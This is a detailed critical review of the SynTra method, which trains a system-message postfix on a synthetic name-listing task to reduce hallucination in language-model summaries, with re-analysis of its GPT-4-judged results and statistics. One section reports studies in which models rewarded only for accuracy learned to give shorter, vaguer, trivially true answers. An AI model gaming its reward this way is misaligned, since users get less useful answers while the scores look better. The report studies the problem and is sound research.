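# SynTra: training on a synthetic name-retrieval task to reduce hallucination in summaries

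## How SynTra works

SynTra, short for "synthetic transfer", is a method for reducing hallucination in summaries written by a large language model. It trains a small addition to the model's standing instructions on an artificial task, finding names in a list, and then uses that addition unchanged on real documents. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024) report that SynTra reduced the share of outputs with at least one unsupported statement in two 13-billion-parameter models. On average, the share fell from 25.8% to 18.3% in Orca and from 35.9% to 33.4% in Vicuna. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the outputs.

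SynTra comes from Microsoft Research and concerns tasks in which the model answers from a text in its prompt. The prompt consists of a context, such as the transcript of a conversation between doctor and patient, and a query, such as a request for a clinical note. Jones and colleagues call such tasks abstractive summarization, meaning that the model answers from the supplied text in its own words, and they include question answering from documents. They assume that the context always contains the information needed for a correct answer, so missing information cannot explain an invented detail.

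### Why hallucination is hard to train against

Training a model to avoid a fault requires measuring that fault many thousands of times. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a meeting summary contains the term "fixed liability response", which the model made up. A simple rule-based checker would have to pick out that term as worth checking and then determine whether it is real. People and other language models do this better, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes.

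Having people check summaries is expensive. For *FABLES* (2024), a study of book-length summaries, annotating a single book took around ten hours and cost $200 to $250. Short texts are cheaper to check, but when Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles for *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, they could afford to cover only a sample of 500 articles from a test set of 11,334. *LongEval* (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarization and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the models' summaries. A SynTra training run, by comparison, goes through 100,000 examples, and the model changes during training, so judgments of its earlier outputs go out of date.

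Automatic substitutes include counting the words an output shares with a human-written summary, breaking the output into single claims and checking each, and asking a second language model to judge the output. Jones and colleagues objected to training on any of these because the substitute may not measure hallucination accurately and may still cost too much. They used GPT-4 to score the final results, about 2,000 outputs for each version of a model, but considered it too expensive to run during training.

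That judgment dates from 2023, and its objection about computation is now out of date. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to penalize unfaithful reasoning steps directly. Training a model of 1.7 billion parameters this way took 29.28 GPU hours, even with the automatic checker running, compared with 35.59 for the standard method. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that rewarding a medical agent only for correct answers raised its rate of fabricated justifications from 16.5% to 31.8%, while a reward that also depended on grounding in the evidence lowered the rate to 4.7%. Both methods rely on an automatic checker, so the objection about measuring faithfulness still stands. For instance, the checker in *MedAgent-R1* may miss misleading emphasis or omitted caveats.

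### Grounding errors and factual errors

Jones and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a grounding error: the output contains information that the supplied text does not support, whether or not that information is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between hallucination and factual error with a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the games were held according to the document and answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but still a hallucination. Conversely, a model whose training data ended in 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest summer games. That answer is out of date but agrees with everything the model had access to, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as hallucination.

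Some researchers would allow statements that are true but unsupported by the source. Maynez and colleagues discuss a summary that correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, although the article did not give the year. They were willing to accept such additions where background knowledge improves the summary. Their data suggest that few additions would qualify, at least with the models of that time, because over 90% of the material that summaries added from outside the article was wrong. For a clinical note, the strict definition seems safer in any case, since a doctor would not want it to include a plausible detail that the patient never mentioned.

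The SynTra paper's formal definition of the hallucination rate accidentally reverses two values. Jones and colleagues define the rate as the average of a function h, which takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 if the prompt supports the output and 0 if it does not. Read literally, this gives a perfectly grounded model a hallucination rate of 100%, and training to lower the rate would produce more hallucination. The rest of the paper makes sense only if the two values are swapped.

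### The names retrieval task

SynTra avoids the difficulty of checking summaries for hallucinations by training the model on a synthetic task, whose examples a program can generate in any quantity. Jones and colleagues require that the model hallucinate often on this task, so that there is something to correct, and that a program can easily detect the hallucinations.

SynTra uses the names retrieval task. In a small example, the prompt lists three names, Elis Smith, Joe James and Ella Towns, and asks for all those that start with E. Suppose the model returns Elis Smith, Elanor James and Ella Towns. A program compares each name with the list as a string and finds that Elanor James is not on it, even though the invented name looks plausible, with the right initial and a surname from the list.

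In the actual task, each prompt contains 100 names, generated at random from the 50,000 most common first names and the 50,000 most common surnames in the United States. The model has to list the full names of the first five people whose first name starts with a given letter, in order of appearance, or all of them if there are fewer than five. Before any training on this task, Orca and Vicuna gave the exact answer in less than 1% of cases and included only names from the list in less than 17%. The second figure is the one relevant to hallucination. The first may partly reflect formatting, because the expected answer is a comma-separated list and the prompt, as printed in the paper, does not ask for commas.

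The prompt specifies the order and number of names so that only one answer is correct. Otherwise, five correct names could appear in 120 different orders, none of them a hallucination. Having a single correct answer lets the training use an ordinary method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), the standard way to train on known answers is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the correct answer, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, and adjust the model to increase the sum. This sum, the log-likelihood, changes smoothly as the trainable numbers change, so gradient descent can work out which way to adjust each of them. A yes-or-no judgment of whether the output contains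 an invented name doesn't change smoothly, so it gives gradient descent no such direction. Jones and colleagues note that optimization methods that don't use gradients could have worked with that judgment directly.

SynTra optimizes the likelihood of one particular answer, although Jones and colleagues describe it as optimizing the true hallucination rate exactly. The training therefore also penalizes a list with the right names in the wrong order, which contains no hallucination. They were aware of this difference and tested for it on 1,000 new prompts. Invented names became rarer there too, including in outputs that still did not match the expected answer.

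Two earlier candidate tasks, reversing the words of a sentence and splicing two sentences by alternating their words, did not work out because the models' mistakes did not look like hallucination. Asked to splice two sentences, a model would often just write one after the other, which fails to follow the instruction but adds nothing that was not in the prompt. Both tasks met the two stated requirements, since the models did badly at them and a program can easily check the answers. A third requirement, which is unstated, is that errors on the synthetic task resemble hallucination. Jones and colleagues judged this by intuition. They tried no other tasks and think better ones probably exist.

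### The postfix

SynTra trains an addition to the system message, the standing instruction that precedes the user's prompt. In these experiments, the system message already includes instructions to be helpful, honest and conservative and to answer "using only the provided context". The untrained models in the comparison received the same message, so any gain from SynTra is beyond what these plain-language instructions achieve.

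Gradient descent cannot improve a written instruction, because words do not change by small amounts. But the model computes with vectors, not words. It splits the system message into tokens and looks up a vector for each token in a table. In these models, each vector is a row of 5,120 numbers. SynTra adds ten more vectors, called the postfix, after the last vector of the system message. These need not correspond to any word, so gradient descent can adjust them. At the start of training, all ten are copies of the vector for a blank space.

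At each training step, the model reads the system message, the postfix and a names prompt. The training program computes how much probability the model gives to the correct list and how that probability depends on each number in the postfix. It then shifts those numbers slightly to raise the probability, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The postfix holds 10 × 5,120 = 51,200 numbers, about one for every 250,000 of the model's 13 billion weights. One graphics processor was enough to train the postfix, whereas full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, needed four.

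Jones and colleagues call the technique prefix-tuning, after Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). The name is a little misleading, because Li and Liang insert trainable vectors at every layer of the network, whereas SynTra inserts them only at the input. That approach is usually called prompt tuning, a name that goes back to Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant's *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). Xiao and Zhu distinguish the two methods in the same way.

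Li and Liang's technique became much weaker when they restricted it to the input. With ten vectors, a GPT-2 model's score for writing restaurant descriptions from data fell from 69.7 to 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written texts. This result suggests that SynTra uses the weaker variant. But GPT-2 was a small model, and Lester and colleagues found that the disadvantage of prompt tuning against training all the weights shrinks as models grow, and disappears at 11 billion parameters on a standard set of language-understanding tests. The models in the SynTra experiments are slightly larger than that.

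Jones and colleagues also had some reason to hope that a postfix would transfer to new tasks better than a change to the weights. Their intuition was that the postfix should act as a high-level instruction. Lester and colleagues had argued that a model with frozen weights has less opportunity to memorize the quirks of its training data. When they trained on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested on questions from school textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, while training all the weights scored 54.3. However, prompt tuning did slightly worse on two of their six test sets. These tests only measured transfer between kinds of question answering, which is a much smaller change than going from picking names out of a list to writing up a medical consultation.

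### The loss and the reference data

Training on names alone carries a risk. The correct answer to a names prompt is always a single line, so it never contains a line break, while a wrong answer may well contain one. A model could then come to avoid line breaks altogether, which improves its score on the names and does nothing for its honesty towards the source. Jones and colleagues call a feature like the line break a spurious attribute: on the synthetic task it appears only in hallucinated outputs, but on other tasks correct outputs can contain it too. On a real task the habit does damage. A model that has come to avoid line breaks might write "The items are:" and stop, because the next thing due is a new line. (Line breaks did become rarer after training on names alone.)

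The remedy is to train on a second kind of prompt at the same time and to hold the model close to its original behavior there. Jones and colleagues combine the two aims in one quantity, which training tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = α × (loss on the names task) + (1 − α) × (loss on the reference data)

The loss on the names task is the negative log-likelihood of the correct list, so it is small when the model assigns that list a high probability. The loss on the reference data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original one, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when both models assign the same probabilities to the same outputs, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The weight α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses, and SynTra uses 0.5.

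The reference prompts come from SQuAD, a public collection of short passages with questions about them. Half of the 50,000 prompts only ask the question. Of the rest, 10,000 also ask the model to explain its reasoning and 15,000 ask it to think step by step, which makes the outputs longer and more varied. The correct answers are not needed, because the target is whatever the original model would have written. If the original model uses line breaks in such answers, training now penalizes the model for dropping them, as it does for dropping other habits, including ones nobody thought to look for.

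The original model presumably hallucinates on some of the SQuAD prompts too, and on those prompts the second term rewards the trained model for continuing to hallucinate. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and conclude from their results on the real tasks that it did no noticeable harm.

To see what the reference data contribute, the researchers also trained versions without them. One condition used 100,000 names prompts, and the other used 50,000 names prompts plus 50,000 reference prompts. This keeps the length of training equal, but the mixed condition both adds reference data and halves the practice on names. If the mixed version transfers better, part of the reason could be that it had less time to overfit to lists of names.

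The paper's description of these versions contains a second error. It gives α = 0 for training on synthetic data alone, but under the formula that value would turn off the names task and train the model only to stay as it was. The correct value is 1, as an appendix confirms. Both errors were already in Jones and colleagues' October 2023 preprint. They look like typos, since models trained on names alone did get better at the names task.

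Jones and colleagues also used the same loss to fine-tune the full model, which made Orca hallucinate more often on average. When the postfix is used, its ten vectors stay at the end of the system message, and the user's prompt contains search results, a meeting transcript or a medical conversation instead of a list of names. The postfix was not trained on any of these, but Jones and colleagues did use real data earlier to choose two settings. They picked the learning rate from two values and the number of vectors from three, based on how much Orca hallucinated on a separate set of search questions. They then kept those settings for the other tasks and for Vicuna.

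## Hallucination rates as judged by GPT-4

Jones and colleagues found that both the postfix and full fine-tuning raised the share of exact answers on the names task from under 1%, and that full fine-tuning did better. On real documents, the comparison came out differently, at least for Orca.

Orca and Vicuna 1.1 are both versions of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama that their developers trained further to follow instructions. Orca's developers trained it on explanations written by GPT-4.

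### Three real tasks and a judge

The search questions come from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries. Each prompt contains a query and ten retrieved passages. Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 queries at random from those that call for a longer answer and have at least one useful passage.

QMSum consists of meeting transcripts with questions about them, such as what the group said about balancing the budget. The models could handle only 2,048 tokens, including their answer, so the prompts contained just the lines that the dataset marks as relevant to the question. These extracts were short enough for 852 questions. Using extracts also made the task easier than summarizing a whole meeting, because the model did not have to find the relevant part.

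The third dataset, ACI-Bench, has 207 conversations between doctors and patients. The model has to turn each one into a clinical note with four sections: history of present illness, physical exam, results, and assessment and plan.

GPT-4 received the source text, the query and the model's output. It listed any passages in the output that the source did not support and scored the output's groundedness from 0 to 10. Jones and colleagues counted every output that scored below 10 as a hallucination, so a clinical note with one invented symptom counts the same as a note with ten.

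The table gives the resulting hallucination rates in percent, and lower is better. The untrained models already had the instruction to use only the supplied text.

| Model | Trained part | Training data | Average | MS MARCO | QMSum | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | None | 25.8 | 12.2 ± 1.0 | 18.1 ± 1.3 | 47.0 ± 3.5 |
| Orca | All weights | Names | 31.3 | 23.7 ± 1.4 | 24.8 ± 1.5 | 45.4 ± 3.6 |
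| Orca | All weights | Names and reference data | 31.5 | 19.6 ± 1.3 | 28.0 ± 1.5 | 47.0 ± 3.5 |
| Orca | Postfix | Names | 23.6 | 9.9 ± 0.9 | 16.2 ± 1.3 | 44.8 ± 3.5 |
| Orca | Postfix | Names and reference data | 18.3 | 10.5 ± 1.0 | 15.8 ± 1.3 | 28.6 ± 3.3 |
| Vicuna | None | None | 35.9 | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 31.4 ± 1.6 | 50.2 ± 3.5 |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names | 58.2 | 51.3 ± 1.6 | 56.9 ± 1.7 | 66.3 ± 3.5 |
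| Vicuna | All weights | Names and reference data | 33.7 | 21.1 ± 1.3 | 29.4 ± 1.6 | 50.5 ± 3.5 |
| Vicuna | Postfix | Names | 48.3 | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 35.7 ± 1.6 | 83.1 ± 2.6 |
| Vicuna | Postfix | Names and reference data | 33.4 | 24.6 ± 1.4 | 33.3 ± 1.6 | 42.3 ± 3.5 |

### Where the gains come from

With reference data, the postfix lowered Orca's average hallucination rate by 7.5 points, or 29%, and Vicuna's by 2.5 points, or 7%. Most of the improvement came from the clinical notes, where Orca's rate fell by 18.4 points, about 82% of its total reduction across the three tasks. On the other two tasks, Orca's rate fell by about two points each. Vicuna's fell by 1.6 points on the search questions and rose by 1.9 on the meetings, so without the clinical notes Vicuna would show no average improvement.

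The averages also give the 207 clinical notes as much weight as the 1,000 search answers. If every output counted equally, the postfix would lower the rate by 3.6 points in Orca and 0.8 points in Vicuna. Both ways of averaging are valid, but someone who mainly wants better search answers should expect reductions closer to these smaller figures.

Jones and colleagues report that Orca improved by 16 points on ACI-Bench, but the figures in their table differ by 18.4. They may have subtracted from the wrong row, since 28.6 is 16.2 points below the rate for the postfix trained on names alone.

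The paper also states that SynTra reduced hallucination for every task and model when the training included reference data. This is true only in the sense that at least one of the two training methods reduced it in each case. On meetings, Vicuna hallucinated more often with the postfix than the original model did (33.3% against 31.4%), and only full fine-tuning lowered the rate. Full fine-tuning did not reduce hallucination in Vicuna's clinical notes. To pick the right method for each task, a user would have to measure hallucination on real documents, which is the difficulty SynTra was supposed to avoid.

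The reference data make a large difference to the postfix. Without them, the postfix raised Vicuna's average hallucination rate to 48.3%, and GPT-4 found unsupported statements in 83.1% of Vicuna's clinical notes, up from 50.2%. A postfix can therefore make a model worse even though it leaves the weights unchanged. In Orca, the postfix trained on names alone did no harm, but it lowered the rate in clinical notes only slightly, from 47.0% to 44.8%. The large gain there appeared only with the reference data. Adding these data helped in five of the six combinations of model and task. The exception was Orca's search answers, where the rate was 0.6 points higher.

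### How much could be chance

Jones and colleagues do not report a test of whether these differences could be due to chance. The calculations below are not theirs and use only the figures in the table. The ± figures closely match the standard errors expected from the number of prompts, so they indicate how much a rate would typically change with a different sample of similar prompts.

For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

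√(SE₁² + SE₂²),

as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests. For Orca's clinical notes this gives √(3.5² + 3.3²), or 4.8 points. The drop of 18.4 points is 3.8 times as large. By the usual convention, a difference of about two standard errors or more counts as significant.

The next table shows the change from the original model after training with reference data, in percentage points. The brackets show the size of each change in standard errors.

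| Model | Trained part | MS MARCO | QMSum | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Postfix | −1.7 (1.2) | −2.3 (1.3) | −18.4 (3.8) |
| Orca | All weights | +7.4 (4.5) | +9.9 (5.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Vicuna | Postfix | −1.6 (0.8) | +1.9 (0.8) | −7.9 (1.6) |
| Vicuna | All weights | −5.1 (2.7) | −2.0 (0.9) | +0.3 (0.1) |

Of the six results for the postfix, only Orca's on clinical notes exceeds two standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation for it even with six results to choose from. Orca's average gain is also well supported, at 4.2 standard errors, but it comes mostly from the same clinical notes. Vicuna's average gain of 2.5 points has a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be noise. The evidence that full fine-tuning made Orca worse on search questions and meetings is stronger than the evidence for any benefit from the postfix.

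This test is probably too strict in one respect. All versions of a model answered the same prompts, and some prompts invite hallucination more than others. Comparing two versions prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. Miller gives the standard error for such a paired comparison as

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two versions' scores on the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. Working out r requires the score for each prompt, and the SynTra paper gives only overall rates. But one can calculate how high r would have to be. A correlation of about 0.4 would be enough to take Vicuna's gain on clinical notes past two standard errors. Orca's two smaller gains would need a correlation above 0.6, and Vicuna's gain on search questions would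 need one above 0.8. The models also chose their words partly at random (at a sampling temperature of 0.7), which tends to lower the correlation. So a paired test might well confirm one more gain, and perhaps three.

The significance test is too lenient in other respects. Several QMSum questions can concern the same meeting, so they are not independent. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard errors on three other benchmarks 1.1 to 3 times as large. If the factor for QMSum were near the top of that range, even the harm that full fine-tuning did to Orca on meetings would no longer be significant, though the harm on search questions still would be.

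The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. The paper reports one set of results for each condition and mentions no repeats with a different random order of the training data. A second postfix trained the same way might do better or worse on clinical notes. Vicuna's hallucination rate on those notes was 83.1% with one postfix and 42.3% with another, so a postfix's effect there can depend heavily on how it was trained.

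The most important number, Orca's rate of 28.6%, has a reported standard error of 3.3 points, but with 207 notes it should be 3.1. The reported error would fit a sample of roughly 182 to 192 notes, so perhaps GPT-4 gave no usable score for the rest. If all the missing notes contained hallucinations, Orca's rate would be about 34% to 37%. That is still well below 47.0%, but the evidence for the improvement would be much weaker.

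### The postfix against full fine-tuning

Jones and colleagues conclude that training the system message instead of the whole model is sometimes necessary. The results for Orca support this conclusion. With reference data, training the postfix gave hallucination rates 9 to 18 points lower than full fine-tuning on every task, and each difference was at least 3.8 standard errors. The fully fine-tuned Orca had learned the names task better but hallucinated more on real documents, at an average rate of 31.5%. Jones and colleagues suspect that a fully fine-tuned model learns more spurious attributes of the names task.

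For Vicuna, the postfix and full fine-tuning had similar average hallucination rates, at 33.4% and 33.7%. Full fine-tuning did better on search questions and meetings, and the postfix did better on clinical notes, but each difference was less than two standard errors. When the training used names alone, full fine-tuning had a much higher average rate than the postfix (58.2% against 48.3%), although its rate on clinical notes was lower.

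The comparison is also not quite fair, because the researchers tuned the postfix's settings on Orca but tried only one group of settings for full fine-tuning. They copied these, including a learning rate of 0.00005, from the developers of Vicuna. The settings suit training Llama on conversations to make it a chatbot, but they may be too aggressive for 100,000 short prompts, at least half of which are lists of names. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have damaged Orca less.

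The results fit this concern. The postfix clearly outperformed fine-tuning on Orca, the model used to choose the postfix settings, but only matched it on Vicuna, the model used to choose the fine-tuning settings. With only two models, this pattern could easily be coincidence, but nothing in the experiment rules out the concern.

Jones and colleagues did not try LoRA, a widely used method that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones, though they mention it as a possible improvement. If LoRA had transferred as well as the postfix, that would suggest the advantage comes from training few parameters, while if it had done as badly as full fine-tuning, the idea that a postfix acts as a high-level instruction would be more plausible. The experiment shows that one way of fine-tuning all the weights harmed Orca, but it does not establish a general advantage for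 system messages.

### Why Orca gained more than Vicuna

Jones and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the models. First, they lacked the resources to choose settings separately for Vicuna, and they expect that doing so would have brought further gains. Second, Orca is the better model and hallucinated much less to begin with, so it might make better use of an improved instruction, while Vicuna might need changes to its weights.

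The paper tests neither explanation, and the second doesn't fit the clinical notes very well. Orca and Vicuna had similar original hallucination rates on the notes, 47.0% and 50.2%, but their gains differ most there. On search questions, where Orca's original rate was less than half of Vicuna's, the postfix lowered both rates by nearly the same amount.

The difference between the two average gains may also be due at least partly to chance. It is 4.9 points with a standard error of 2.6, or just under two standard errors. Results from more models would have helped to settle this. Jones and colleagues did train postfixes for two Llama 2 models, but they lacked the resources to have GPT-4 judge the outputs.

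### How far to trust the judge

All the results in the table depend on GPT-4's judgments, which vary greatly with the prompt. Jones and colleagues first used a published prompt from *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), which instructs GPT-4 to classify whether the source supports the response, contradicts it or does not contain enough information. GPT-4 then found hallucination in less than 3% of outputs, which they considered far below the true rate. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 had classified 81% to 83% of answers from Microsoft's New Bing correctly, but it often accepted statements that contradicted the source.

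They then wrote a stricter prompt, telling GPT-4 to check each piece of information, especially numbers, dates and names, and to ignore differences in wording. They also described the task as validating another language model's output. The full prompt is proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the measurement, and the paper reports no comparison between this judge and human readers. The absolute rates mean little when one prompt gives less than 3% and another gives averages of 26% and 36% for the untrained models, though the stricter prompt may well be the better one.

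Studies that did compare GPT-4 with people found very different levels of accuracy:

- Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, describe a groundedness judge developed at Microsoft, with a member of the SynTra team among the authors. On 266 examples, GPT-4 gave the same score as a human, on a scale from 1 to 5, in 60% of cases. It came within one point in 80.5%.
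- Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had people mark unsupported passages in answers to MS MARCO questions. GPT-4-turbo caught 90.6% of the answers with hallucinations, but only about a third of the answers it flagged actually contained any.
- *RAGBench* (2024) is more encouraging. With a published prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 93% of examples from one dataset. (Agreement can be high simply because hallucination is rare, since a judge that approves everything will then usually be right.)

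None of these studies used the SynTra prompt, so they only suggest what could go wrong. The result from Magooda and colleagues is especially worrying because SynTra counts any score below the maximum as a hallucination, so a one-point disagreement, between 9 and 10, changes the verdict. If the SynTra judge flagged answers as readily as the one Niu and colleagues tested, only about 4% of the original Orca's search answers would contain a real hallucination, rather than 12.2%.

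A judge that makes many mistakes can still rank two models correctly. Suppose it catches a share s of the outputs with hallucinations and wrongly flags a share f of the others. Then

judged rate = f + (s − f) × true rate.

Let s be the share of hallucinated summaries that GPT-4 flags, and f the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. If s and f are the same before and after training, the judged difference in hallucination rates is s − f times the true one. With s at 90% and f at 10%, a true drop of 10 points would appear as a drop of 8, so errors of this kind make SynTra look less effective than it is.

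The argument fails if training changes the outputs in a way that affects GPT-4's judgments. *Orca 2* (2023), which uses GPT-4 to judge a later model on the same three kinds of task, notes that such judges can favor long texts or text similar to their own. A postfix that changed the style of the clinical notes could therefore lower the judged hallucination rate without making the notes more accurate.

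A model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less even when the judge makes no mistakes, since a single unsupported statement is enough for an output to count as hallucinated. Niu and colleagues found that longer responses generally contained more hallucinated passages. Jones and colleagues were aware of this possibility and also counted the medical details in the notes with software that does not rely on GPT-4.

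## Checks that do not rely on the judge

Jones and colleagues ran two checks without GPT-4, in case the trained models had only learned to write less or in a style GPT-4 favors. They compared outputs with human-written answers and counted the medical details in the clinical notes. They also counted line breaks to test their explanation of why the reference data help.

### Scoring well by saying less

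An answer can be fully supported by its source and still be almost useless. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report, and is told that wind energy is renewable and clean but also has some challenges. Its test of grounding therefore also checks whether an answer addresses the request. Three language models act as judges, and an answer that all three consider inadequate counts as inaccurate even if it is fully grounded. This rule lowered the scores of the nine models tested by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which updates the test, keeps the rule. The SynTra evaluation has no such check, since GPT-4 scored only whether the output was grounded.

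Models do learn this shortcut when training rewards only accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward the share of correct claims in an answer, and the model learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that a model trained on a similar score drifted towards general statements that are trivially true. Both studies concern factual errors, but the same shortcut would work for grounding errors. Chen and colleagues avoided it by also rewarding detail and relevance. With that reward, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 points on average, and the answers contained 23% more correct facts.

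SynTra has less of this risk because its training used GPT-4's verdicts only to choose two settings. But the correct answer to a names prompt contains at most five names, so the training might accidentally make a model terser.

### Overlap with human-written answers

BLEU measures how many of the words and short phrases in an output also appear in a human-written answer, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and pairs of words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Jones and colleagues compared each output with one human answer (the last one, if the dataset had several).

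With the postfix and reference data, Orca's BLEU score on the MS MARCO search questions rose from 10.5 to 13.8 and its ROUGE-L score from 25.3 to 29.7. Vicuna's scores rose less, from 8.7 to 10.2 and from 22.1 to 23.8. The scores hardly changed on the QMSum meetings, where Orca's BLEU went from 6.2 to 6.3 and Vicuna's from 5.9 to 5.7. By this measure the outputs did not get worse. Jones and colleagues also take the gains on search questions as indirect evidence of less hallucination, because invented content does not appear in the human answers and so should reduce overlap with them.

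The scores for full fine-tuning undermine that second inference. When all of Orca's weights were trained on names alone, its BLEU score on search questions was 13.9, slightly higher than with the postfix, but its judged hallucination rate nearly doubled. Either GPT-4 was badly wrong about those answers, or overlap can rise along with hallucination. Jones and colleagues note that the version of Vicuna with the highest average judged rate also had the lowest overlap. But that version had broken down almost completely, as its clinical notes show, so even a crude measure would detect the failure.

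Shorter outputs could explain the higher scores. If the human answers are short, trimming a long output removes words that don't match them, which raises the overlap whether or not those words were true. The paper doesn't report output lengths, but there are signs that outputs got shorter. The share of Orca's search answers with a line break fell from 12.4% to 6.9% with the postfix, and to zero after full fine-tuning on names alone, so lists and second paragraphs probably became rarer.

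*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of question answering, found that answers of more than 100 tokens from the model Mistral consistently got low ROUGE scores, whether or not they were accurate. The study also compared ROUGE and a language model judge with human verdicts on 200 answers. ROUGE did far worse, with an agreement score of 0.14 against 0.72 for the judge. (The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods differed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.)

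Jones and colleagues did not compute overlap for the clinical notes, where the improvement was largest as judged by GPT-4, although ACI-Bench includes reference notes. Medical experts checked and rewrote these reference notes, and four annotators then marked unsupported passages for removal (Yim, Fu and colleagues, *ACI-BENCH*, 2023).

### Medical details in the clinical notes

For the clinical notes, Jones and colleagues used Text Analytics for Health, a Microsoft service that picks out medical terms. They kept 19 medical categories, such as diagnoses, symptoms and medication names, and added quantities. A term in the note counts as a grounded entity if it also appears in the conversation, and as ungrounded otherwise. A model that merely wrote less would tend to lose both kinds at about the same rate.

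The table shows the average number of entities per note. The grounded share is the percentage of all entities that are grounded. Jones and colleagues report only the counts, but *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022) uses this kind of share, which it calls "precision-source", to measure hallucinated entities. The last column repeats GPT-4's judgments for comparison.

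| Model | Trained part | Training data | Ungrounded | Grounded | Grounded share (%) | Judged hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | None | 9.9 | 17.2 | 63.5 | 47.0 |
| Orca | Postfix | Names | 7.8 | 16.0 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| Orca | Postfix | Names and reference data | 8.0 | 16.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Orca | All weights | Names | 2.0 | 5.8 | 74.4 | 45.4 |
| Orca | All weights | Names and reference data | 6.3 | 15.1 | 70.6 | 47.0 |
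| Vicuna | None | None | 9.4 | 17.6 | 65.2 | 50.2 |
| Vicuna | Postfix | Names | 4.7 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 83.1 |
| Vicuna | Postfix | Names and reference data | 6.3 | 15.0 | 70.4 | 42.3 |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names | 1.4 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 66.3 |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names and reference data | 5.3 | 14.5 | 73.2 | 50.5 |

With reference data, the postfix cut ungrounded entities by 19.2% in Orca and 32.3% in Vicuna. It cut grounded entities less, by 1.4% in Orca and 14.8% in Vicuna. (The paper's text gives 36.5% for Vicuna's ungrounded entities, but that figure comes from other rows of its table.) The grounded share rose from 63.5% to 67.9% in Orca and from 65.2% to 70.4% in Vicuna, so writing less does not fully explain the drop in ungrounded entities in either model.

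However, the two models differed greatly in how many grounded entities they lost. Orca's notes lost an average of 0.3 grounded entities and 1.9 ungrounded ones. Vicuna's lost 2.6 and 3.1, which is a poor tradeoff if the missing details matter to a doctor. Jones and colleagues say that the postfix does not significantly reduce grounded entities, yet they criticize full fine-tuning of Vicuna for removing many of them. The difference between the two methods is small for Vicuna, at 14.8% against 17.6%.

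Counting grounded as well as ungrounded entities makes it easy to spot a model that has broken down. Vicuna with all its weights trained on the names task alone produced 84.9% fewer ungrounded entities, the largest reduction of any version. It also produced 99% fewer grounded entities, so a typical note contained almost nothing from the conversation. Counting only ungrounded entities would have made this version look the best. Jones and colleagues think it overfitted to the names task and warn against fine-tuning the whole model without reference data.

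### Why the entity counts and GPT-4's judgments differ

With reference data, full fine-tuning removed 36.5% of ungrounded entities in Orca and 43.2% in Vicuna, compared with 19.2% and 32.3% for the postfix. The share of grounded entities was also higher with full fine-tuning. But GPT-4's judgments show no improvement in the clinical notes of either fully fine-tuned model.

Orca's postfix is a bigger problem, because the paper's strongest result depends on it. Adding reference data lowered Orca's judged hallucination rate from 44.8% to 28.6%, but the number of ungrounded entities rose from 7.8 to 8.0 and the grounded share barely changed. The entity counts support a somewhat better grounding of Orca's notes with the postfix, but they do not confirm the large additional gain that GPT-4 found with the reference data.

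The two measures may disagree partly because GPT-4 judges a whole note, while the software counts single terms. Full fine-tuning could therefore have removed many ungrounded entities without improving the judged rate.

Matching terms also misses errors in how a note combines them. A note could say that the patient has stopped a drug the doctor has just prescribed, even though every term in it comes from the conversation. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, scored summaries of 800 articles separately for errors in entities, in relations between them and in quantities. The average correlation between the three scores was only 0.15, so a method could plausibly reduce one kind of error without reducing the others. The reference data may have helped Orca make fewer false statements about the right terms, but the published figures are not enough to show this.

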